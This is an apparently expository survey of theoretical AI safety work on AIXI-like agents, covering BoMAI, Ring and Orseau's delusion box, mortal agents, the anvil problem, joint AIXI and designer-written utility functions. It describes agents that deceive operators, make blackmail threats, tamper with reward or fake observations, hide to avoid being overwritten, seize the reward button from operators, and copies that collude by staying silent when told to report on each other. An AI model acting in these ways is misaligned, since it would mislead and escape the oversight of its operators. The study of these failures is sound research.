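The remaining case from the earlier table is the one in which work with hidden mistakes earns more presses than honest work. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to give a convincing answer, which will be correct only as far as the operator can recognise a correct one. They don't regard this kind of deception as dangerous, because people can discover it and adjust their methods. If a solution proves faulty, the operators can return with a new proposal and ask for the best argument against it, and each round should make them better judges.

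That plan is reasonable for mistakes that people survive and notice. But the operator leaves the room with the answers and may act on them. BoMAI has no incentive either to make an answer harmful or to avoid harm that she won't detect before the episode ends.

Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it high reward, and it would have no incentive to call off the threat afterwards. They argue that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing when she leaves. This protects her against a threat she knows about, as long as she can tell which of her later actions would carry it out. They also think a threat of global catastrophe would probably not be BoMAI's most credible one.

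In the 2022 paper, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss five approaches and their main concerns about each: myopia (the approach behind BoMAI), imitating people, choosing at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best, avoiding risk, and inferring people's goals from their behaviour.

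## The delusion box: an agent that can rewrite its own inputs

An agent that presses its own reward button, shows pictures to a camera or overwrites a memory cell is changing its own inputs. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, replaced all such tricks with one imaginary device, the delusion box, and asked which kinds of agent would use it. According to LessWrong's *Delusion box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau worked out how certain an agent must be about the box before using it, and argued that agents without any reward can go wrong in much the same way.

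### How the box works

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau split the agent's environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment contains everything the designers care about, such as the kitchen a robot should clean. The box applies a function *d* to every observation from the inner environment and passes the result to the agent.

The agent itself writes this function. Each of its actions combines an ordinary action in the inner environment with a program for the box to run at that step. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. For simplicity, nothing in the inner environment can access the program.

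The agent has to learn from experience that part of its output changes its own input, just as AIXI learns everything else. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to give the box's existence the high probability their arguments need. An agent with a dogmatic prior might never assign it that probability.

They compare four agents, all of which predict and plan as AIXI does. The agents differ only in their utility functions and in how much weight they give to future steps:

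| Agent | Utility at each step | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | The reward it has just received, from 0 to 1 | The next *m* steps, equally |
| Goal-seeker | 1 when its observations show that the goal has been reached, which can happen only once, and otherwise 0 | All, but each counts half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeker | 1 if it predicted its latest input correctly, otherwise 0 | The next *m* steps, equally |
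| Knowledge-seeker | Minus the total prior weight of the programs that still fit its history | Only the step *m* steps ahead |

AIXI is a reward-seeker with the universal prior. The knowledge-seeker's utility follows from how AIXI learns. Each percept eliminates programs, so the less weight remains, the more the agent has learned. Utility is the negative of the remaining weight, so if that weight falls from 1/8 to 1/64, the utility rises from −1/8 to −1/64. Since only the utility at a distant step counts, the agent will accept learning little for a while if this leads to a bigger discovery.

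### When a reward-seeker uses the box

Let *P* be the probability the reward-seeker gives to the box's existence, and *r* the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves it alone. If it programs the box to output a reward of 1, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and, at worst, 0 if it doesn't. This plan is worth at least *P*. If it leaves the box alone, it gets *r* if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so that plan is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*). The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

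$$P > Pr + (1-P), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

For three levels of pay this gives:

| Reward without the box (*r*) | Gain per step if the box exists | Greatest loss per step if it doesn't | Threshold for *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 |

An agent that already gets a high reward needs more certainty that the box exists, because it has less to gain from using it. At *r* = 0.9 the box adds only 0.1 per step, while a mistake could lose the agent 1, so it must think the box is ten times as likely to exist as not, a probability of about 0.91. If *r* were 1, the agent would already be getting the maximum, and the argument would give it no reason to use the box.

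Giving honest work a high reward may not protect designers, because the threshold is only an upper limit on the *P* at which the agent switches to the box. The derivation assumes that an agent that is wrong about the box never receives reward again. If the agent can try the box for one step and then go back to work, as in the earlier test of the reward button, a much smaller *P* is enough. With 1,000 steps ahead and *r* = 0.9, the threshold falls to about 1%.

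Ring and Orseau note that the Gödel Machine would not stop the agent from using the box either. The Gödel Machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, but the proof would measure improvement by the same reward.

### An agent that isn't deceived

The name "delusion box" is misleading for the reward-seeker, because the agent can use the box and still observe the world accurately. Its percept consists of a reward and other information about the world, and it can program the box to change the reward to 1 and leave the rest alone. It can still see the kitchen fill with smoke, and may even see what reward its operators tried to send. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and take in information.

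The comparison with drugs connects the box to wireheading, which is named after 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains neglected food to stimulate themselves. Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), describes the delusion box as, in a sense, a formalisation of wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the word in the same way, for an agent that interferes with the measurement itself rather than exploiting one that works as built but captures the goal poorly.

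By this distinction, AIXI with a smile counter exploits a poor measurement when it prints pictures of smiles, and it wireheads when it rewires the counter. The result is the same for the designers, but a better counter would help only against the pictures. A reward-seeker with a delusion box replaces the counter's output, however accurate it is.

### False observations and easy predictions

The goal-seeker receives no reward, but it can still have a reason to use the box. Suppose its goal is a clean kitchen. Its utility function has to recognise a clean kitchen from observations, and the box can supply those observations. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so the agent also prefers the faster method. If the box could produce a convincing view of a clean kitchen in one step, and cleaning takes eight, then by Ring and Orseau's argument the agent would use the box once *P* exceeds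 2^(1−8), or 1/128. If cleaning were as fast as faking, the threshold would be 1 and the argument would not apply.

The goal-seeker has to replace what it sees, so unlike the reward-seeker, it blinds itself. But it need not believe that the kitchen is clean. Its history records its own actions, including the program it wrote for the box, so it can infer that the picture is false. Its utility function, however, depends only on the picture. To address this, Hibbard proposed model-based utility functions, which are defined on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations.

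The prediction-seeker favours inputs it can predict, and a real kitchen is hard to predict. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so the number of errors an agent makes before it settles on a hypothesis is roughly the number of times the total weight must halve to reach that hypothesis's weight. Suppose the programs that contain a box have a combined weight of 2⁻¹⁰, and the one program that describes the true environment has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent then needs about 10 errors to become convinced that there is a box, but about 1,000 to learn how the kitchen works. Well before it understands the kitchen, it will program the box to output something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros, and predict that perfectly.

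Those zeros come from a program the knowledge-seeker wrote itself, so they cannot help it decide which of the environments with a box it is in. If it always used the box, the remaining weight could never fall below 2⁻¹⁰ in this example. By studying the kitchen, it can bring the weight down towards 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and so get a higher utility. Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeker will not use the box consistently, though it might use it occasionally.

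Their argument strictly covers only an idealised knowledge-seeking agent that can already predict the results of its actions. They expect an agent that has to learn to predict them to behave similarly. Hibbard also points out that the argument depends on programs in the box being unable to generate truly random observations. If they could, the agent might give itself an endless supply of surprises.

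### Knowledge and noise

Randomness outside the box causes the same problem. Tossing a coin that is known to be fair always surprises the agent, but teaches it nothing about which world it is in. If the coin has either two heads or two tails, the first toss reveals which, and further tosses teach it nothing. An agent that seeks surprise therefore prefers the fair coin, while one that seeks information prefers the other. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that the two aims coincide when all the environments under consideration are deterministic, but that noise distracts the agent that seeks surprise.

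*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent that maximises information, measured by how much it expects its beliefs about its environment to change. The paper shows that this agent does not treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI is not guaranteed to do.

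Aslanides (2017) tested these agents in small simulated mazes using AIXIjs, software that runs simplified versions of AIXI and its relatives in a web browser. In one test, he put a tile that produced random observations next to the starting point. The two surprise-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the tile, while the information-seeker ignored it and kept exploring. In an ordinary ten-by-ten maze, with agents that learned about each tile separately, the information-seeker visited 98.8% of the reachable tiles in 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs. The two surprise-seekers visited 86.9% and 72.7%. Aslanides partly attributes the lower score to the difficulty of planning when an agent's utility has no upper limit.

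### Whether a knowledge-seeker serves its designers

Ring and Orseau suggest that the knowledge-seeker may be the agent best suited to the real world, where an agent has many ways to deceive itself. It is the only one of their four agents that behaves in the way its definition was meant to produce. But that definition was meant only to make it learn, and the designers may have wanted it to do something else, such as clean a kitchen.

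Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* describes its agent as completely autonomous, because it needs no teacher and explores its world instead of maximising arbitrary rewards. This removes the reward channel that AIXI wireheads, but also the designers' means of telling the agent what they want. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard similarly objects that the knowledge-seeker's utility and horizon are so specialised that they offer no general way to keep other agents, built for human purposes, from deluding themselves.

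One of Aslanides's experiments shows how a knowledge-seeker can appear useful by accident. The maze contained a single dispenser, which gave out reward with a probability of 75%. Once the surprise-seekers knew where it was, it was the only unpredictable thing left, so they stayed beside it, as they would have done with a source of noise anywhere else. On average, they collected more reward than the AIXI-like agent that was trying to get reward, a result Aslanides could not explain.

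The knowledge-seeker would eventually learn a great deal about what its designers intended, since people are part of its environment, but it would have no reason to carry out that intention. Suppose it is uncertain how a town would cope without electricity. It could learn something by asking the residents, but it would probably learn more by cutting the power. Its utility function doesn't include the harm to the residents, so it would hold back only if cutting the power reduced what it could learn later, for instance because somebody might switch the agent off. It avoids inescapable traps to preserve its own opportunities to learn, which protects people only when harming them would also limit those opportunities.

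Resources such as laboratories and telescopes, and the freedom to experiment, would help the agent learn, so Omohundro's argument about power applies to it too. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that AIXI-like agents can seek power as a direct result of maximising empowerment, roughly their influence over their own future experience, even when power brings no immediate gain in reward. The argument concerns agents that combine reward with a drive for empowerment, so it does not apply directly to a pure knowledge-seeker, but it is a reason not to assume that a curious agent is harmless.

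### When the environment can rewrite the agent

The agents so far risk nothing by using the box, because they cannot die. But Hutter expected AIXI to avoid wireheading because wireheading would soon kill it. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau make the agents mortal.

The agent's code is now stored in the inner environment, like a file on a disk, and the environment can both read and overwrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is stored there. In the companion paper, Orseau and Ring (2011), *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, the environment could only read the code.

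For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which has a utility of 1 when its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They then consider a special case in which the file can contain only the reward-seeker or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. In this case, the reward-seeker can also still receive everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, alongside the box's reward.

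In this case, an optimal reward-seeker with intact code always sets its reward to 1. If the environment replaces it with the simpleton, its reward is 0. Its total reward therefore equals the number of steps its code stays intact, which is what the survival agent maximises. The two agents also have the same horizon, so they have the same best policy.

Suppose the agent looks 1,000 steps ahead and can stay either in a workshop or in a locked vault. At each step, there is a 1% chance in the workshop that somebody will permanently overwrite its code, and a 0.01% chance in the vault. It can expect about 99 steps of intact code in the workshop and about 952 in the vault, so it chooses the vault. The useful work it could do in the workshop doesn't affect this choice, because the box gives it a reward of 1 per step in both places.

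The reward maximiser can still see the threats it needs to avoid, because it replaces only its reward. A goal-seeker must choose between a view of the real world and a false one that satisfies its goal. Ring and Orseau think it might first look for a safe place and use the box there, or pursue its goal without the box if that isn't too dangerous. It could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeker has a harder choice, because every useful warning about the world also gives it a chance to predict wrongly.

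### How far the survival result reaches

Ring and Orseau present their claims as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as theorems, though they give proofs where they can. Hibbard notes that their arguments for the box are written formally but are not complete proofs. The equivalence with the survival agent is easy to verify in the special case. It is plausible that it extends to real reward-seekers "under reasonable circumstances" and to agents that still have to learn about their environment.

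The result depends on what happens after the agent loses its code. If the simpleton set the box to 1 instead of 0, the reward-seeker would lose nothing by being overwritten and would have no reason to hide in the vault. The companion paper explores a similar choice, the Simpleton Gambit. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it as an offer of more reward than the agent could get in any other way, in return for making itself able to take only one default action. A utility maximiser accepts the offer if it is genuine, whereas the survival agent would refuse. The reward-seeker therefore values survival only as a means to reward.

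A designer might try to use this by promising the agent full reward after shutdown. The agent would have to believe the promise, and it would then have a reason to get itself shut down as soon as possible instead of cleaning the kitchen. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) examines the related worry that an agent could rewrite its own goal into something trivial and then try only to survive.

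An agent that hasn't yet reached the box can also have an incentive to survive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that the mere possibility of tampering with its reward later gives an agent a strong reason to preserve itself now.

An agent whose goal is to survive is not necessarily good at surviving. Ring and Orseau argue that the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. Suppose that whenever the agent presses a certain button, the environment deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent assigns this a high enough probability, it never presses the button again. If the button later became harmless, or opened the only shelter from some greater danger, the agent would not find out. It is stuck in the same way as the AIXI that idles because of a dogmatic prior.

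The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, because it would learn nothing if that code were replaced with something too simple. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make the agent more timid. But they argue that it would not become a survival agent, because it would have to leave safety to keep learning.

### Simulated wireheading

Aslanides also built a simple version of the reward-seeker's choice by adding a blue tile to a maze in which an AIXI-like agent was searching for a dispenser. The dispenser gives a reward of 100, and each step carries a penalty of 1. If the agent reaches the blue tile, it modifies its own sensors, and every later reward becomes about 10¹⁶, close to the largest whole number the software can represent exactly.

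The agent planned six steps ahead. At first it looked for the dispenser as usual. As soon as the blue tile was within six steps, it went straight to the tile instead. From then on every action brought the maximum reward, and the agent stopped doing anything useful.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, reproduced this test and added three variants. In their versions, the blue tile

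- replaced the reward signal with the maximum,
- changed the reward function so that every state of the maze earned the maximum,
- replaced everything the agent saw with the sight of dispensers, or
- changed the process that produces observations so that every tile looked like a dispenser.

The AIXI-like agent went for the tile in all four tests. The tests with false observations worked because their reward depended on what the agent saw. Majha and colleagues' causal diagrams indicate that an agent has no incentive to alter its observations if they don't affect its reward. Ring and Orseau's agents differ in the same respect, since the reward-seeker doesn't need to alter its observations but the goal-seeker does.

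The mazes ranged from 7 to 20 tiles across. Agents with too little computing power to plan far ahead sometimes missed the opportunity to wirehead, but those that planned far enough ahead took it consistently. This fits the theory, though the tests make wireheading easy. The agent knew the map from the start, apart from the dispenser's location, and a known tile offered a reward about a hundred trillion times larger than it could earn by doing the intended task. The tests therefore confirm that such an agent uses an opportunity it can foresee, but they don't measure how hard it would be to discover one, which Ring and Orseau's model represents as raising *P*.

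## A robot run by AIXI that does not know it has a body

Ring and Orseau made their agents mortal by storing the agents' code where the environment could overwrite it. Standard AIXI acts on its environment from outside and keeps choosing actions until the last step, whatever happens. But if AIXI controls a robot, the computer that chooses the actions is a physical object in the robot's environment. AIXI could wreck this computer without understanding what it was doing. The robot would then stop working, and AIXI would lose all its future reward.

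### A player outside the game

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change how he makes decisions. They call this view dualist, after René Descartes's separation of mind and body.

AIXI cannot give up this view. Its hypotheses take its actions as input, so they can describe what follows an action but not how AIXI chose it. Because AIXI is uncomputable, no program could model the robot's computer and work out all its choices. The true description of the robot's world is therefore missing from AIXI's hypotheses, and AIXI cannot add it by learning from evidence.

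Yudkowsky called one result the anvil problem. In this thought experiment, engineers somehow obtain a computer that can run AIXI, install it in a robot and reward it for scientific discoveries. The robot does so well that they let it design its own experiments. It then drops an anvil on its own computer to see what happens.

In every future that AIXI compares, it chooses an action at every step until the last. Its hypotheses are programs that supply only percepts, so none of them can represent AIXI losing the ability to choose. AIXI may expect a loud noise, a broken casing and some new knowledge about metal, and then expect to carry on. It may know that its designers want the robot intact, and it would lose reward if the robot were destroyed, but it doesn't know that its choices depend on the computer under the anvil.

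### Death as a black picture

One possible repair is to add programs that halt, so that some hypotheses predict that percepts will end when the anvil lands. Critics answer that an instruction to halt takes extra bits, and that AIXI can never have seen evidence for it because its percepts have never stopped. If the instruction takes ten bits, the halting program has 1/1024 of the weight of the same program without it, and that ratio stays the same until the anvil lands.

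Defenders of AIXI reply that it doesn't need the idea of death. When AIXI compares plans, percepts that stop are equivalent to an endless black picture with a reward of 0, which its programs can predict. This prediction need not take many extra bits, because a program that models the robot's camera by the laws of physics already implies a black picture once an anvil has crushed the camera.

AIXI could leave the anvil alone without being certain of this. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left and earns a reward of 0.6 per step, or 600 in total. If the experiment is harmless, AIXI will learn enough from it to earn 0.65 per step, or 650 in total. If it is fatal, AIXI will get nothing. The expected reward from the experiment is below 600 if the probability that it is fatal exceeds 1/13, or about 8%.

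This reply covers the camera and the reward receiver, which AIXI can study like any other objects. If they share a casing with the computer, AIXI will protect the computer too, without knowing why it matters. But if the computer is in a separate box, AIXI may take the box apart for spare parts, expecting to control the robot as before. For the same reason, critics expect an approximation of AIXI to fail to see the benefit of a faster processor. AIXI itself would gain nothing from one, since it already has unlimited computation.

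Its defenders can extend their reply to the separate box. A crushed computer sends no signals to the motors, so its destruction would look to AIXI like a world in which no action has any effect from some step onwards. Some computable program also describes that world, so AIXI can represent the practical consequences of its own destruction. But it may not give them enough weight before the anvil falls.

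### Pain and a careful upbringing

Engineers could fit pressure sensors around the computer and lower the reward whenever something hits it. AIXI would not need a concept of its body to learn from this "pain". It would notice that knocks lower its reward, and that harder knocks lower it more. A program that extends this pattern to anvils is likely to be shorter than one that makes an exception for them. People also rely on pain, and those who cannot feel it often injure themselves badly, so it seems unfair to demand that AIXI manage without it.

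Engineers could also supervise AIXI's early experience, as parents keep children away from dangers they don't yet understand. They could punish it for going near the computer at all. One of AIXI's defenders suggests that it might be easier to bring up than a teenager, because it explores only when it expects to benefit.

These methods work best when the danger has a milder version that AIXI can survive. A tap from a hammer can reasonably warn AIXI about an anvil, but a rehearsal of a power cut could teach it the wrong lesson. Suppose the engineers switch the computer off for an hour. AIXI takes no steps while the power is off. When the power returns, AIXI sees that the clock has jumped forward an hour and receives its next reward as usual, which suggests that unplugging the computer is harmless. The engineers would have to add a punishment, and they can do this only for dangers they have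 thought of.

AIXI could also tamper with pain signals, as with any other reward, and cut the wires to the sensors instead of protecting the computer.

As AIXI's defenders point out, any learner, including a person, can die from a danger that nothing has prepared it for. But people avoid many fatal dangers they have never experienced in a milder form. They see or hear of others dying, and infer that the same would happen to them because they have similar bodies.

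AIXI could likewise watch an anvil crush the computer of an identical robot and see that robot's arm stop moving. But in AIXI's hypotheses its own arm is a special case, because actions from outside the world control it. A program in which the arm stops responding once the computer is crushed needs extra bits, and AIXI's own experience so far doesn't favour it over a simpler program without that rule. With ten extra bits, it would have about 0.1% of the two programs' combined weight, far below the 8% needed in the example.

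### Gentle brain surgery

Engineers could provide the missing evidence by interfering with the computer without doing lasting damage. If they swap the wires to the motors, AIXI will see the right arm move when it chooses to move the left. It can learn this rule like any other fact about its environment.

AIXI learns less when engineers interfere with the computation itself. If they make the computer output "right" when AIXI would have chosen "left", the history records "right" and the right arm moves, so AIXI has no mismatch to explain. Under the usual extension of AIXI to such cases, the agent continues from the recorded history and learns nothing about its environment from the override itself.

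A variant of AIXI ignores the recorded actions and instead recalculates what it would have chosen at every past step, using those choices as the inputs to its programs. If the recalculated choice was "left" but the right arm moved, the programs must account for the difference, and a short way to do so is to model how interference with the computer affects the arm. An agent that has learned this has reason to expect that an anvil falling on the computer would interfere with it permanently.

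This variant provably copes with any computable tampering as well as AIXI would cope with an environment that altered its actions in the same way. The argument that gentle tampering would teach the robot about the danger of an anvil is informal, and it requires the engineers to finish their lessons before the robot can seriously harm itself. A real machine could also only approximate the best action, so with more computing time it might recalculate its past choices, get different answers, and mistake its earlier errors for tampering.

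### An agent that doubts its actions matter

In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes nearly the opposite mistake. He imagines an approximation of AIXI running on a physical computer in an indestructible box, so anvils are no threat to it. One wire carries percepts in and another carries actions out. The world outside follows simple laws, which the agent can discover.

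At least two models then predict everything the agent sees:

- In the control model, the agent's outputs set the signals on the outgoing wire, and everything else follows physical law.
- In the physics model, everything follows physical law, including the computer in the box, and the agent's outputs have no separate role.

The models make the same predictions because the computer, by following physical law, puts exactly the agent's outputs on the wire. But the control model must also specify where in the world those outputs take effect. Christiano supposes that this takes 10,000 bits, so the physics model has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the control model's weight.

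The physics model describes the world well but doesn't help the agent choose an action, because it predicts the same future whatever the agent outputs. This would be harmless if these were the only two models, because the physics model would add the same amount to the value of every action and the choice would depend only on the control model.

Models of intermediate length cause the trouble. In one of Christiano's examples, the physics model has an added rule that a particular string of 19 bits brings a large reward. If the rule takes 100 bits, this model has 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times the weight of the control model. The agent therefore sends the string, receives no special reward, discards the model and tries another string. It could never test all such models, so its behaviour might stay erratic for as long as it runs.

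One objection from commenters on the essay was that for every model in which a string brings reward, there is another in which it takes the same reward away, so the two should cancel. But rough cancellation is not enough, because if the second model is just one bit longer, half the weight of the first remains, which is still vastly more than the weight of the control model.

Another objection was that AIXI's programs receive the actions as input, without needing bits to describe them, and have to predict only the percepts. Hutter did define them that way, but the control model still needs bits to specify where the actions enter the world. Receiving the actions as input helps the control model more if the physics model needs many bits to describe the agent's computer, but Christiano's example assumes that this description follows from simple laws.

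A third objection was that an approximation of AIXI cannot simulate a world that contains itself, because it would have to simulate itself running the simulation, and so on without end. Christiano considers a similar objection. The agent can easily check what the control model predicts for the outgoing wire, but it has time to check the physics model at only a few steps. If it treated each unchecked bit as a coin toss, the physics model would lose half its weight with each one, and its advantage would be gone after 10,000 bits.

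He doesn't think designers should rely on this. A sensible reasoner can suspect that a theory is exactly right without calculating all its consequences, as people do with physics. The agent might also be able to watch its own circuits at work, which would make the physics model hard to ignore.

AIXI itself has some protection from this kind of despair, because a physics model that included its computer would not be computable. The problem affects approximations, the only versions anyone could build. How serious it is depends on how an approximation searches for models, and the essay gives no example of a running program that fails this way.

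### What joint AIXI proves

Both arguments suggest treating actions as events in the world. The most direct way is to give AIXI a prior over entire histories, in which a program prints the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter could find no detailed analysis of it. They call the resulting agent joint AIXI.

Joint AIXI differs from standard AIXI in what it learns from its own actions. Suppose two programs each have a weight of 0.5. In the first, the agent pulls the left lever nine times out of ten, and in the second, only once in ten. When joint AIXI considers pulling left, the first program's weight rises to 0.9, so that program largely determines the reward joint AIXI expects. Standard AIXI leaves both weights at 0.5 until a percept arrives. In decision theory terms, joint AIXI reasons evidentially because it treats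 an action as evidence about the world, while standard AIXI reasons causally and considers only the action's effects.

Wyeth and Hutter test the joint prior on a simple environment in which the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and gets the same number back as its reward. They prove that, for some infinite sequence of actions, the joint prior never reliably learns this rule. However long the sequence runs, there are always later steps at which the probability it assigns to the correct reward is below 1 by at least a fixed margin. The standard prior avoids this failure because one of its programs predicts every reward in this environment correctly.

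A small change, normalising the joint prior, removes this failure. Because some programs stop printing, the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum, so 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. The normalised prior learns to predict every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to noisy environments, but they leave the question open.

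The proof of failure concerns the worst possible series of actions, as if an adversary had chosen them. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a series, so Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. Their theorems also do not cover an agent that crushes its computer, uses it for spare parts or turns down an upgrade. The anvil problem remains an informal argument. It is persuasive for a standard AIXI that has had no guidance, but weaker for one that its engineers have prepared well.

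### An agent that predicts itself

Another problem is that joint AIXI's own behaviour may lie outside the hypotheses it considers. These hypotheses are programs that are computable in a weak sense, but joint AIXI itself probably isn't, so possibly none of them matches the true history of the agent and its environment. If none does, the usual guarantee that predictions converge on the truth doesn't apply.

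Adding the agent to its own list of hypotheses doesn't solve this. The addition changes the agent's beliefs, which can change its choices and make the description on the list out of date. The agent needs a list that already contains the agent using it.

One way to get such a list is to use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. A program might query the oracle about its own output and then print the opposite, which would make any definite answer wrong. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random in such cases. Wyeth and Hutter consider a version of AIXI with this oracle an excellent approach to the boundary problem.

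Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles in their framework, embedded universal predictive intelligence, and add their own universal predictor, which the programs among its hypotheses can consult. Each hypothesis is now a "universe", a single program for the agent and everything around it. The agent predicts its next action, updates its beliefs after acting, then predicts the next percept and updates again. Because the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge on the truth.

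Such an agent can also reason about others like itself. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent separately choose whether to cooperate. Suppose each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if neither does. If only one defects, it gets 1 and its twin gets 0. An agent that is 90% sure its twin will make the same choice expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54 from cooperating and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that treats its twin's choice as fixed always expects more from defecting.

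The agent can notice the similarity without a special rule because a program that describes two similar agents can use much of the same code for both. That makes the program shorter than one that describes two unrelated agents, so the universal prior gives it more weight.

### What self-prediction does for self-protection

The same reasoning could help with a danger that an agent can meet only once. If the agent sees an anvil disable a similar robot, short programs that model both robots will tend to predict that an anvil would disable the agent's robot too. Unlike standard AIXI, the agent can also consider the possibility that its actions come from the computer on the floor.

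The way the agent plans limits this benefit. When it looks for the best policy, it replaces the forecast of its own later actions with the actions that would bring the most reward. It may therefore still plan as if it could make intelligent choices after the anvil has fallen. Versions that plan only a few steps ahead and use that forecast for the rest might foresee the loss better.

Meulemans and colleagues don't require their theory to cover cases where the agent or the environment modifies the agent's policy. An anvil dropped on the computer is an extreme example, so their results don't establish that the agent would protect itself.

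Self-prediction can also make exploration harder. An agent that treats its actions as evidence may avoid an action even if it doesn't expect that action to cause disaster, because taking it would suggest that the agent already lives in a universe with little reward. Meulemans and colleagues call correcting such beliefs safely an open challenge.

Under the framework, the agent still maximises reward. If it understands that its computer, power supply and reward receiver are all parts of one vulnerable machine, it has better reasons to protect them from its operators as well as falling anvils. Seizing the reward button would bring it as much reward as before, and it would be less likely to destroy itself in the attempt.

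Cooperation between similar agents does not necessarily benefit their designers either. In the example, cooperating brings both twins more reward, whatever that reward measures. If designers told one copy to report on another, both might get more reward by keeping quiet.

Meulemans and colleagues also leave open how an agent could safely rewrite its own decision procedure while keeping the goals of its previous version. A solution would preserve this agent's original goal, which is reward.

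## AIXI with a utility function written by its designers

An agent that maximises reward has a reason to seize whatever delivers the reward, even if it understands its own body. Designers could instead replace the sum of rewards with a utility function that describes what they want. AIXI would keep its programs, its weights and its way of planning.

Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* rigorously defines a version of AIXI whose designers write its utility function. The work was partly motivated by the argument that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense no matter what rewards they gave it. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that, for safety, people may want a utility function they can specify themselves and replace without changing the rest of the agent.

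### A score for every history

The percepts no longer need to contain a reward. The designers provide a function *u* that gives a non-negative score to every possible history, and the agent follows the policy with the highest expected score:

$$\pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}} := \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi^{\pi}}[\,u(h)\,]$$

Here *h* is a whole history, and ξ^π is the probability of each history under the universal prior if the agent follows policy π.

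Ordinary AIXI is the special case in which *u* is a discounted sum of rewards, and the knowledge-seeking agents are special cases too. But *u* can also assign a value to a history as a whole. For example, the designers of a cleaning robot could give 1 to every history in which, during the first year, the kitchen looks clean every evening and the robot never breaks a plate, and 0 to all others.

Under some scoring rules, the agent has no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent scores only the first time it takes a certain action, such as pressing a button. A first press at step *t* scores 1 − 1/*t*, which is 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that never presses the button scores 0.

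The rule gives 0 to the history with no press, but almost 1 to a history that is identical for a million steps and then contains a press. The score may therefore depend almost entirely on later steps, however many have been seen. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such rules by requiring *u* to be continuous, which means that for any margin, a long enough opening stretch of a history must determine its score to within that margin. Discounted rewards meet this condition. For example, if rewards are at most 1 and the reward at step *t* is multiplied by 2^−*t*, all the rewards after step 10 add less than 0.001 in total.

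Continuity guarantees a best policy because the agent has finitely many actions and percepts. It can behave in only finitely many ways over the first *n* steps, and one of these must come within a small margin of the best. This margin shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

The condition limits what designers can ask for. A rule that gives 1 if no accident ever happens and 0 otherwise is not continuous, because an accident can follow any number of safe steps. Some rules of this kind do have a best policy, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. To get the guarantee, designers must set a deadline, as with the robot's first year, or make later accidents count for less, even if they care about all accidents equally.

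### Scoring the world instead of the view

The robot's rule depends on how the kitchen *looks*, because a history contains only actions and percepts. A good photograph in front of the camera therefore satisfies the rule as well as a clean kitchen does. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent used the delusion box for the same reason.

Since the history includes the robot's actions, the designers could give a utility of 0 to any history in which it holds something in front of its camera. But the robot might dim the lights instead, or get a child to hold the photograph. The rule would have to penalise every trick, including ones the designers didn't foresee.

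Bill Hibbard's remedy, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, is to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from its history, and then scores the state of the world in that model:

$$u(h) := \sum_{z} P(z\mid h,q)\;u_q(h,z)$$

In this formula *q* is the model, and *z* is one course of events inside it, including events that the agent hasn't observed. If a clean kitchen scores 1 and a dirty one scores 0, and the model gives a 0.3 probability that the kitchen behind the photograph is clean, the utility is 0.3, however good the photograph is.

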